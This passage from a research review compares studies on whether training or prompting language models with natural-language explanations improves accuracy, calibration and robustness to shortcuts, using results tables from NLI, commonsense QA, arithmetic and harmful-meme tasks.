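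They also shuffled the explanations so that each one came with the wrong input. If extra writing practice alone improved robustness, shuffled explanations would help too. For BART-large at 1,000 examples, shuffled explanations lowered accuracy by 2.11 points on CAD and 2.51 on the hard subset, where real ones had raised it. So the content of the explanations matters on those tests. But on HANS, shuffled explanations did better than real ones for BART-large (+0.86 against +0.44) and T5-large (+3.02 against −1.13). The small changes on HANS are therefore no evidence that explanations taught these two models why word overlap is an unreliable cue.

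The results on CommonsenseQA were more mixed. The larger BART and GPT-2 models generally improved with explanations, while the others tended to become less robust when trained on all 7,598 examples. Most changes on the hard subset were about the size of their standard errors. Ross and colleagues found only 43 telltale features in this dataset, so it may have contained few shortcuts for explanations to correct.

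The kind of explanation also mattered on CommonsenseQA. At 1,000 examples, BART-large gained 2.2 points on the ordinary test set with ECQA explanations of why the right answer is right. It lost 4.1 points with explanations of why the other answers are wrong, and 2.3 with paragraphs that combined the two. Cutting the longer explanations to the length limit for the shorter ones did not remove the losses. But GPT-2-medium gained from all three kinds, and slightly more from the combined paragraphs, so which kind helps most depends on the model.

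No single test can show whether a model is robust. Ross and colleagues compared how explanations changed each test score across all their NLI models and training sizes. The changes on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap, and CAD, which tests it on edited inputs, had a correlation of only 0.271. Explanations may therefore make a model more robust to edited inputs without making it rely less on word overlap.

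### Nineteen other datasets

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested on a much wider range of data. They fine-tuned T5-Large and the open model OLMo-7B to produce labels with explanations, then evaluated them on 19 datasets not used in fine-tuning. Nine were NLI datasets, including HANS. Six involved judging whether evidence supports a claim, and four involved judging whether a machine-written summary is true to its source.

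The training examples came from either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. Yang and colleagues trained on 1 to 128 examples per label (starting at 4 for OLMo), or on the whole dataset. They measured performance with macro F1, which scores each label on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

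T5 gained little from more examples. On e-FEVER it levelled off after two per label, probably because its pretraining had included other NLI datasets. OLMo started low and kept improving. Its highest average score came from training on all of e-FEVER, but 128 random examples per label did nearly as well.

Choosing the examples carefully made little difference. Yang and colleagues tried picking examples that the model was unsure about and picking a varied, representative set. They also tried discarding examples whose explanations a separate model considered unacceptable. No method consistently beat random selection at improving label predictions. The source of the examples mattered more:

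| Model and training data | NLI | Fact-checking | Summaries | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| T5-Large, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 per label from e-SNLI | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 per label from e-FEVER | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 63.2 |

The model that did better on its own training source did worse on other datasets. The OLMo model trained on e-SNLI scored 86.0 on e-SNLI's test data but only 53.6 across the nine other datasets with three labels. Its counterpart trained on e-FEVER scored 69.2 on its own test data and 59.3 on the other nine. Better explanations cannot account for this advantage, since the e-FEVER explanations scored well below those in e-SNLI on an automatic quality measure. The e-FEVER inputs are longer and come from fact-checking, so they may resemble more of the test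 data.

OLMo scored higher on HANS after training on e-FEVER (65.9) than after e-SNLI (51.7), while T5 scored higher after e-SNLI (58.2) than after e-FEVER (43.3). On four of the 19 datasets, even the best model in the table, OLMo trained on e-FEVER, was no more accurate than always giving the most common label.

Yang and colleagues used baselines that also learned to explain, either from the whole dataset or from randomly selected examples. Their results show that a few hundred explained examples can transfer about as well as a full dataset. Because they did not train a label-only model, we can't tell whether the explanations helped or a few hundred plain labels would have done equally well.

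### A planted cue

The strongest evidence that explanations discourage shortcuts comes from *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023), in which the researchers created the shortcut themselves. They selected 1,000 training examples for a task with two labels, so that an irrelevant feature appeared in all 500 examples with one label and none of the 500 with the other. In one training set, every offensive post mentioned a username and no inoffensive post did. The main features they used this way were the length of the input, a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership of one of two clusters found by an algorithm. The clusters matter because a person reading the examples would be unlikely to notice them.

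Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, on examples in which a planted cue correlated with the label. They trained it to give either a label alone or a human-style explanation followed by a label, then tested it on 500 examples without that correlation. To measure how much the cue hurt performance, they repeated the training on 1,000 ordinary examples. The tasks were e-SNLI (reduced to entailment or not), ComVE, SBIC, and CREAK, in which the model judges whether a factual claim is true.

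| Task | Label-only, ordinary training | With explanations, ordinary training | Label-only, planted cue | With explanations, planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |

The planted-cue columns are averages over cues. On e-SNLI, the cue lowered the label-only model's accuracy by about 20 points and the explaining model's by about 5. The correlation between predictions and the cue was also lower for the explaining model, at 0.179 versus 0.494 on e-SNLI and 0.232 versus 0.540 on CREAK. On ComVE, the label-only model hardly used the cue, so explanations had little to correct and did not improve accuracy. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks.

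This benefit does not require a more knowledgeable teacher. In another version, Davinci wrote the training explanations itself, starting from ten human examples and seeing the correct label each time. Training on these explanations raised accuracy over the label-only model by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. This comes close to the test missing from Hsieh and colleagues' distillation experiments.

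Irrelevant explanations also helped, but much less. When Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same label, the average gain over the label-only model fell from 10.25 points to 2.85. They suggest that writing any explanation may distract the model from the cue. But after the swap, the correlation between the cluster cue and the model's predictions became negative (−0.427 on CREAK and −0.303 on e-SNLI), so the model was still responding to the cue or something related to it.

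### Why the planted cue gives a different result

The strength of the cue probably explains much of the difference from Ross and colleagues' results. When a cue matches every training label, only the explanations can distinguish the real task from the cue. With a weaker cue, some labels contradict it, and the label-only model can learn from those exceptions.

Ludan and colleagues checked this on e-SNLI with the cluster cue. With almost no correlation between cue and label, the label-only model was 2.4 points ahead. With a perfect correlation, the explaining model was 18.6 points ahead, and it took the lead only when the correlation exceeded about 0.8. For two equally common labels and a cue present in half the examples, the share of examples in which cue and label agree is

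(1 + *r*) / 2,

where *r* is the correlation. At *r* = 0.8 the share is 90%, so about 100 examples in 1,000 contradict the cue. Those exceptions were roughly enough to make explanations unnecessary. This is one task and one cue, and the threshold may be different elsewhere.

It would fit the decline that Ross and colleagues saw with more data, since a larger sample of SNLI contains more exceptions to each shortcut. Few natural shortcuts are likely to match the labels perfectly. The large statistics that Ross and colleagues report for SNLI are consistent with this, because they measure how certain an association is rather than how strong, and among 549,000 pairs even a weak association can be nearly certain. Ludan and colleagues' test data came from the same source as their ordinary training data and kept its natural shortcuts. Their results therefore show that explanations protect against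 the planted cue, but not whether they also protect against the word overlap already in SNLI.

The effect of explanations also depends on model size. Averaged over tasks and cues, explanations raised the score of Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, by 6.85 points under a planted cue, but raised that of Ada, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion, by only 1.78. Without a planted cue, they lowered Ada's score by 13.2 points and Davinci's by 1.75. The much smaller BART-base and T5-base followed the cue less when they learned to explain, but were no more accurate. Ross and colleagues tested models close to these sizes, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. They also found that larger models within a family generally benefited more. However, the 13-billion-parameter Curie got 95% of Davinci's gain.

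The order of the outputs may have affected the results, because Ross and colleagues' models gave the label first and Ludan and colleagues' models gave the explanation first. An explanation written first can keep the model from basing its label on the cue, but a bad explanation can lead to the wrong label, as in Zhou and Tan's pipeline. Writing the explanation first would then mainly help models that write good explanations, which fits the results by model size. But Ludan and colleagues did not train a label-first version of Davinci on the same planted cues, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading the explanation before choosing the label and how much came from learning to write it.

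## Why does training on explanations help on some tasks and hurt on others?

Training on PaLM's explanations raised a small T5's accuracy on ANLI by six points, while training on human explanations lowered the accuracy of a T5 of the same size on ECQA by five points. Hase and Bansal (2022), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a framework that helps to interpret such results. An explanation can be an input to the model, a target that the model learns to produce, or a prior, which makes training favour some solutions over others. The conditions under which an explanation helps differ between these roles.

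### Input, target or prior

To serve as an input, an explanation has to exist when the model meets a new example, and nobody has explained that example yet. One way round this is for a model to write the explanation *e* from the input *x*. If the writer has not seen the true label *y*, its explanation cannot contain information about *y* that is missing from *x*. In symbols,

I(y; e | x) = 0.

Such an explanation can still help by spelling out a step that the classifier would miss or bringing in knowledge from a larger model. The alternative is to retrieve an explanation that someone wrote for a similar training example, which works only if the same reason applies to both examples and the model can find that explanation. According to Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Hase and Bansal built an artificial task on which retrieval models improved when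 given explanations as inputs.

Training on explanations affects later predictions only by changing the model's weights. It should therefore help when writing explanations requires the model to learn features of the input that the label also depends on, and that it would learn slowly from labels alone. If the model already learned those features in pretraining, there is little to gain, and learning to write explanations may make its label predictions less accurate.

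Attention regularisation, which Kamp and colleagues studied, is an example of a prior. The model never reads or writes the explanation, which here is a highlight. Training minimises

L = L_task + L_attention,

where the second term measures how far the model's attention weights differ from the words that people marked. Across six datasets and four small models, the effect varied with both the task and the model, although BERT did benefit when tested on unfamiliar topics. One might expect the best results from highlights that are enough, without the rest of the text, for a model to make its prediction. Kamp and colleagues did not find this.

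Free-text explanations are mostly used as targets, inputs or both. An explanation-first model has the explanation as a target during training and uses it as an input when predicting the label at test time. A label-first model uses it only as a target. Comparing the two orders therefore shows whether a model benefits from using its own explanation as input.

### Does the student learn to reason?

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) tests whether a student trained on a teacher's explanations learns the teacher's reasoning and applies it to new questions. It uses three multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities, with two choices per question). The teacher, an open model called Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each training question and its correct answer and wrote an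 explanation. The students were three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The paper calls the explanations chains of thought, but this report treats them as explanations because they average only 36 tokens and each gives a reason for one answer.

One QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. Mistral's explanation is that bodybuilders are typically stronger than nerds, which could help them throw faster. In some versions of the experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each explanation or kept only some of them. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy.

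| What GPT-2 learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Explanation, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Label, then explanation | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Shuffled explanation, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled explanation | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

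Both orders beat the label-only model, and label-first beat explanation-first for all three students on all three datasets. A label-first student answers before it explains, so its gain cannot come from writing out its reasoning first, and at test time it can skip the explanation entirely.

The results of shuffling the words in explanations are even harder to reconcile with the idea that students learn to reason. When the explanation came after the label, GPT-2 learned nearly as much from shuffled words as from proper sentences, and the largest loss from shuffling for any student was three points. When the explanation came before the label, shuffling made accuracy collapse, though part of that collapse may have nothing to do with reasoning. GPT-2 scored 32.9% on QuaRel, well below the 50% it would get by guessing between two answers, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Wadhwa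 and colleagues saw this happen in a related test that replaced random words with a mask symbol. Students trained to write heavily masked explanations before the label often produced mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

In that test, explanation-first students fell below the label-only baseline once 60% of the words were masked. Label-first students beat the baseline until more than 60% were masked, then roughly matched it. So the student needs only some of the words in an explanation to benefit from it.

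To find out which tokens mattered, Wadhwa and colleagues applied integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output, to an explanation-first GPT-2. They kept the 15 tokens that contributed most to the label. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Appending only these tokens to the label worked as well as appending the whole explanation, in order or shuffled. They also paid people to choose up to 15 important words from each of about 2,000 QuaRel explanations. Those words raised GPT-2's accuracy to only 67.1%, possibly because people often chose fewer of the useful words.

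Fifteen words close in meaning to the label, chosen with an older technique called Word2Vec, gave almost no gain, so text related to the answer is not enough. These words are the same whatever the question is, so a label-first model can learn to predict them from the label alone. To predict "strength" and "throw", it has to connect the question with the answer, which may then make the answer easier to find on similar questions. The words don't have to form an argument, but they do have to suit the example. In line with this account, BART-large lost accuracy on two of Ross and colleagues' robustness tests when they paired inputs with explanations of other inputs.

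Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether explanation-first students gain only from the extra computation that comes with more tokens. They trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the label. As that number increased to about 11, accuracy improved, sometimes substantially, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never reached the accuracy achieved with real explanations, so extra computation can explain some but not all of the gain. It cannot explain the gain for label-first students, who write nothing before the label.

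Putting the label before the explanation doesn't always help. Veerubhotla and colleagues put it first and still saw losses on ECQA. The kind of explanation may be one reason. ECQA's paragraphs also discuss the wrong answers, which lowered BART-large's accuracy in Ross and colleagues' experiments, while Mistral's short explanations support only the right answer. The models also differed, which may be another reason.

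### When the wording gives the label away

The students above had explanations only as targets at test time. *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) used them as inputs, with very few labels: 16 training examples per class, or 48 for e-SNLI, plus as many for tuning. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 to write explanations. Since GPT-3 wrote poor ones when it wasn't given the label, *FLamE* had it write one for every possible label. Suppose the premise describes men playing frisbee in the woods, and the question is whether a group is playing. GPT-3 might write "Men are playing a game of frisbee" for "true" and "Frisbee is not a type of game" for "false".

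RoBERTa, a classifier with 355 million parameters, then reads the input with each explanation in turn and scores every label. If *e*₍ₖ₎ is the explanation written in defence of label *k*, the system predicts

ŷ = argmax over *y* of [ max over *k* of *f*(*y* | *x*, *e*₍ₖ₎) ].

The prediction is the label with the highest single score across all the explanations. RoBERTa is trained to pick the correct label even when the explanation supports a different one, so it can learn to ignore a bad explanation. The final system also combines this classifier with one that is given no explanations.

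The table compares it with models that learned from the same few examples. Babbage is a much smaller GPT-3 model than Davinci.

| Model | e-SNLI | e-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, label-only | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Davinci, label-only | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Davinci, label-first | 70.1 | 55.7 |
| Davinci, explanation-first | 50.6 | 57.6 |
| FLamE with Babbage's explanations | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| FLamE with Davinci's explanations | 84.3 | 71.9 |

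Zhou and colleagues report that FLamE beats Babbage by 17.6 points and Davinci by 5.7 on e-SNLI. The larger figure is misleading as evidence for explanations, because the Babbage in that comparison also explains its answers and scores 60.3%. RoBERTa without explanations did slightly better than FLamE with Babbage's explanations. The gain of about six points with Davinci's explanations is real but depends on a model nearly 500 times the size of the classifier. Davinci's own accuracy fell on both datasets when it explained its predictions, by 28 points on e-SNLI when the explanation came before the answer.

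Most of the explanations were also bad. Three of the researchers rated the explanations for 20 examples in each condition. On e-SNLI, only 45% of Davinci's explanations for the correct label logically supported it, although 95% contained a phrase typical of that label, such as "implies" for entailment or "not know" for neutral.

To test whether the classifier relied on these phrases, Zhou and colleagues randomly replaced nouns and verbs in the test explanations, so that "The man is smiling, not frowning" could become "The sailor is creating, not working". If the classifier relied on the information in an explanation about the premise and hypothesis, this should have changed many predictions. It changed 4.5% of predictions on e-SNLI and none on e-HANS. Swapping in explanations from other examples with the same label changed 7.5% of predictions on e-SNLI and 11.5% on e-HANS.

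Zhou and colleagues conclude that label-specific phrases are the key to the gain. Their test shows that the classifier barely needs the content of the explanations. It is weaker evidence that the phrases matter, because RoBERTa still sees the premise and hypothesis and could have relied on them instead. On e-SNLI, after the nouns and verbs had changed, the highest score came from an explanation for a different label 45% of the time.

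GPT-3 used the phrase that matched the label, such as "we do not know" for "neutral", in 95% of its e-SNLI explanations for correct labels and 75% of those for wrong ones. If it had always used the matching phrase, the phrase would reveal only which label it had been asked to explain. Because it did not, a missing phrase may help the classifier identify labels that GPT-3 could not easily justify. If so, the explanation helps by passing on a large model's assessment of the label, and its stated reason matters little.

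### Eighteen tasks

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, looked for a pattern across many more tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, sentiment, topics, paraphrase, NLI, word meanings and pronouns. For each dataset, they compared a label-only model with an explanation-first model trained on 20,000 explained examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer.

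Training on explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On QQP, where the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, though a search for better training settings reduced the drop to 4.7 points. On CR, a sentiment dataset, it fell by 0.2 points. Accuracy also fell on some tasks when Zhu and colleagues used other student models or had newer models write the explanations.

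Training on explanations helps with arithmetic because it lets the model write out intermediate results, whereas a label-only model has to answer a multi-step problem immediately. The explanations here are chains of thought, so these gains do not show that a sentence justifying a sentiment label would help a model choose that label.

Repetition may have made the arithmetic gains look larger. Zhu and colleagues collected 20,000 examples from a small dataset by going through it repeatedly and gathering several explanations for each problem. With 720 training problems, as in the version of SVAMP that Hsieh and colleagues used, each problem would appear about 28 times. If the label-only model trained on the same repeated problems, it saw identical answers each time, while the model trained on explanations saw varied solutions.

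#### Accuracy and confidence

The same study measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each question, took the most common answer as the prediction, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They then sorted predictions into ten equal ranges of confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

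ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|,

where *N* is the number of predictions and *B*ₘ is the set of predictions in range *m*. Lower is better. With explanations, the error fell on 12 of the 18 tasks. On GSM8K it dropped from 0.581 to 0.037.

Much of that drop follows from the rise in accuracy. When a model is overconfident in every range, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its overall accuracy. If its accuracy rose by 50.9 points and its confidence stayed the same, its error would therefore fall by 0.509, close to the 0.544 that Zhu and colleagues observed. This also helps explain why changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks.

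But higher accuracy cannot explain every improvement in calibration. Accuracy fell on 11 tasks and calibration improved on 12, so on at least five tasks the explaining model was less accurate but better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to output only a label can keep reducing its training error by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. A longer target leaves less room for this. For someone deciding which predictions to check by hand, better calibration may be worth a small loss of accuracy, although sampling ten explanations per input takes a lot of compute.

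#### Bad explanations and easy tasks

On three tasks where explanations had hurt accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to the label-only level, so the harm came from what the explanations said rather than from having to write something before the label.

They then examined 100 cases in which the label-only model was right and the explaining model was wrong. In 57% the explanation was illogical, in 18% it missed the point, and in 23% it merely restated the problem. In the other 2%, the reasoning was sound but the label was wrong. So the explaining model nearly always chose a label that followed from its explanation, but the explanation was flawed.

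Two of their examples suggest that explanations may also hurt because labels partly reflect conventions of the dataset. In one, a news story reports that Sun Microsystems is postponing a conference for its users. The model explains that the story concerns a company's decisions and predicts "business", but the dataset label is "science and technology". In the other, the model assigns the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" to "entity", explaining that it asks about a position, but the correct category is "human beings". Neither explanation is absurd. A model can learn the conventions from thousands of labelled examples, but general reasoning may contradict them.

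Zhu and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to difficulty, with harder tasks gaining more. They tried three measures:

- The length of GPT-3.5's explanations had no correlation with the change in accuracy (0.001).
- The length of explanations by LLaMA-2 before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.71.
- The label-only model's accuracy, with low scores counting as difficult, had a correlation of 0.93.

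The last measure is partly circular because the change in accuracy is the explaining model's score minus the label-only score. A low label-only score automatically makes a large gain more likely, while a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points. The arithmetic datasets probably also strongly influence both of the higher correlations, so "difficult" may mean little more than "requires several steps".

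The effect of output order may depend on the same distinction. Zhu and colleagues trained only explanation-first models, so some of their losses might disappear if the label came first. Wadhwa and colleagues tested both orders but included no arithmetic, where a label-first model must answer before doing the calculation. On SVAMP, Hsieh and colleagues' student model, which answers without writing anything first, gained about three points from explanations. LLaMA-2 gained more than 40 by writing the solution first, but it is a much larger model. A reasonable guess is that explanations should come first when the model has to work out the answer, and after the label or in a separate output when it can recognise the answer directly. Testing this would require training the same model in both orders on both kinds of task.

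### Imitating explanations without the inference

A recent comparison suggests that a task's difficulty alone does not make explanations useful. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied images with overlaid text, where the picture and the words are harmful only in combination. In one, a printer produces hundred-dollar bills above the words "look like a million bucks". Neither the picture nor the phrase is harmful, but together they hint at counterfeiting. Recognising the harm takes an inference, so an explanation that states the connection ought to teach a model more than the label "harmful" does.

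Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text, on their own dataset, MuPHI, and on three sets of real memes. To produce the explanations, three other models each wrote an argument for the correct label, and a fourth merged the arguments. The scores are macro F1 on test data from the same source as the training data.

| Training | MuPHI | Facebook Hateful Memes | Harm-C (Covid) | Harm-P (politics) |
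|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Label and explanation | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| Reward for correct labels | 95.8 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| Reward for correct labels and sound reasoning | 96.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

Training on explanations lowered the score on three of the four datasets. The paper's text gives label-only scores of 88.4 for MuPHI, 78.0 for Harm-C and 74.5 for Harm-P, which differ from those in its table. The table's figures for Harm-C and Harm-P are probably right, because they match the three-run averages the paper reports elsewhere. The losses are large with either set of scores.

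The model trained on explanations correctly described the bills in the printer image and quoted the text. It then read the combination as a message of "financial empowerment" and called it benign. Saha and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a template for writing explanations but not how to infer the verdict from the evidence. The low scores are consistent with this, but a single example cannot establish it. Another possible reason for the low scores is that the MuPHI explanations, which average 115 words, left the label with too little weight in training, as may have happened to Veerubhotla and colleagues' label-first models. The 38.3 on Harm-C is also low enough that the model may have given nearly every meme the same label.

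The last two rows of the table come from reinforcement learning. The model, already fine-tuned on labels, wrote several explanations with verdicts for each image, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict was correct, the model beat label-only training on two datasets and did worse on the other two. With an added reward for reasoning, it beat label-only training on all four. This model had more training than the label-only one, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that the problem was imitating explanations word by word, and that writing an explanation before the verdict can work.

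A separate four-billion-parameter language model awarded the points for reasoning. It checked whether the explanation connected the image with the text, relied on evidence already stated, and led to the verdict. The grader was not given the image, so an explanation that reasoned soundly from a false description of the image could still earn full points for reasoning.

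## Do explanations in a prompt help a model classify from a few examples?

Most of the models above learned from explanations through weight updates. Someone with only a handful of labels is now more likely to put them in a prompt and leave the weights alone. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, say the main advantage of this approach over fine-tuning is that it doesn't need large amounts of task-specific training data. Prompting also works with models whose weights are private.

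A plain prompt lists a few pairs (x, y) and then the new input x′. A prompt with explanations lists triples (x, e, y) before x′. The model continues the pattern by writing an explanation e′ and then a label y′, so it works as an explanation-first model.

Explanations in the prompt could help in two ways. They may show the model what the labels mean. Because they come before the answers, they also lead the model to write its own explanation, e′, before it answers, which gives it room to reason. The instruction "think step by step" can also give it that room, without example explanations. Placing each explanation after its answer, as (x, y, e), removes this second benefit.

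Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues used that order on 40 difficult tasks in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022). They compared real explanations with controls such as scrambled explanations and explanations of other examples. Real explanations did better than the controls, so the gain depended on the link between an example and its explanation. But the gains were modest unless the researchers tuned the explanations on a small validation set, and only the largest models benefited. Ye and Durrett, also in 2022, found small to moderate gains for most of the models they prompted.

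### Adversarial test sets

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, asked whether explanations in a prompt make models less prone to shortcuts. They gave five models eight examples per prompt, mostly from e-SNLI, with each explanation before its label. The test data included seven adversarial NLI datasets, among them HANS and ANLI.

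The experiment used three sets of explanations. The first was written by people and came from e-SNLI. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the second without seeing an example, and the third after seeing one human explanation per label. The table gives average accuracy on the adversarial NLI data, calculated from He and colleagues' scores by counting ANLI's three parts separately.

| Model | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT, no example | ChatGPT, human examples |
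|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 49 | 41 | 53 |
| Zephyr 7B | 57 | 56 | 55 | 64 |
| Vicuna 30B | 58 | 57 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59 | 56 | 46 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

Human explanations helped only two of the five models, although they raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs for all five. One reason may be that the models imitated the form of the explanations. Given the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", Zephyr wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her, which repeats the input without identifying the contradiction. When the prompt used ChatGPT's explanations instead, Zephyr wrote that the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

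When ChatGPT had no example to follow, its explanations were long and sometimes inconsistent. When He and colleagues asked it for shorter ones, Mistral's average over all the test sets rose from 46.4% to 56.2%, above the 53.5% it reached with human explanations. Three of four annotators had preferred ChatGPT's explanations to human ones, so people's preferences poorly predicted which explanations would work in a prompt.

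GPT-3.5-turbo was less accurate with mismatched explanations than with none, whether the researchers swapped explanations between examples or attached random human-written ones. This shows that the content of explanations affects accuracy, but not how. A mismatched explanation might obscure what the labels mean, or it might teach the model to write something irrelevant before it answers.

Honda and Oka repeated the method with newer models and added the comparison that He and colleagues lacked. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy over the three parts of ANLI.

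| Eight examples in the prompt | ANLI average |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 64.4 |
| Labels only, with an instruction to think step by step | 68.8 |
| An explanation of the correct label | 68.2 |
| An explanation for every possible label | 70.9 |

Adding explanations of the correct label to the examples raised GPT-4o's score by nearly four points, but so did telling the model to think. These explanations seem to have done little more than prompt GPT-4o to reason.

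Adding explanations for every label, an idea that FLamE had applied with a trained classifier, raised accuracy by about two more points. This gain did not appear when Honda and Oka only told GPT-4o to consider why each label could be correct, without showing it how. The model often wrote generic step-by-step reasoning instead and averaged 68.5%. Examples can therefore teach a way of comparing labels that the model does not adopt from an instruction alone.

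The method can lower accuracy on ordinary data. Explaining the correct label lowered SNLI accuracy for three of the five models, including GPT-4o. Explaining every label reduced the accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 85.5% to 80.5% on SNLI and from 81.1% to 70.8% on QQP.

### Six benchmarks, four models

The broadest comparison is from Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all released in 2024. Besides ECQA and e-SNLI, they used four datasets without human explanations:

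- SNARKS asks which of two nearly identical statements is sarcastic.
- Boolean Expressions asks whether a formula such as "not True and True" is true.
- Causal Judgment asks how a typical person would answer a question about the cause of something in a short story.
- GSM8K, the arithmetic dataset, is not a classification task.

Each prompt contained six examples, drawn from inputs the model had misclassified when given no examples. The explanations came from people where available, from the tested model, or from an outside model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini). Every explainer knew the correct label. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and five runs, with examples chosen at random from each model's errors.

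| Dataset | No examples | No examples, step by step | Plain examples | Self-written | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean Expressions | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal Judgment | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
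| GSM8K | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

GPT-4o-mini's explanations beat plain examples by 8.4 points on average, but nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from two datasets, SNARKS and Boolean Expressions. On the other four, the average gain is 1.5 points.

Human explanations barely changed average accuracy on e-SNLI, which was 72.6% with them and 72.4% without, a difference of less than one pair in a dataset of 168. Accuracy changed more for individual models, rising from 73.5% to 80.7% for Llama-70B and falling from 67.9% to 60.9% for Mistral. On ECQA, human explanations lowered average accuracy by nearly two points.

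On e-SNLI, o3-mini's explanations hurt performance badly, mostly for Llama-70B, which fell to 43.5%. The instructions to the explainer may be partly responsible. For this dataset alone, Dhaini and colleagues asked for a single sentence that did not hint at the label. Under the same instructions, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that two older people on a bench might be holding hands. A reader cannot easily tell whether that supports "neutral" or "entailment". Banning hints this strictly can remove the reasoning that connects the evidence to the label, which is what the model needed to learn.

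### How much comes from writing out the reasoning?

When the explanations came from people or an outside explainer, the prompt included an instruction to explain before answering. The gain over plain examples therefore includes any benefit from reasoning at test time. The closest baseline, an instruction to think step by step with no examples, scored 75.2% on SNARKS. That closes more than three-quarters of the gap between plain examples and examples with GPT-4o-mini's explanations. On Boolean Expressions, the same baseline closes about 60% of the gap.

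The averages conceal a difference between models:

| Model | SNARKS: plain examples | SNARKS: step by step | SNARKS: GPT-4o-mini's explanations | Boolean: plain examples | Boolean: step by step | Boolean: GPT-4o-mini's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.9 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Llama-70B | 78.1 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 61.9 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Llama-8B | 49.4 | 70.9 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 82.6 | 92.6 |
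| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 58.5 | 75.1 | 59.0 | 44.9 | 73.0 |

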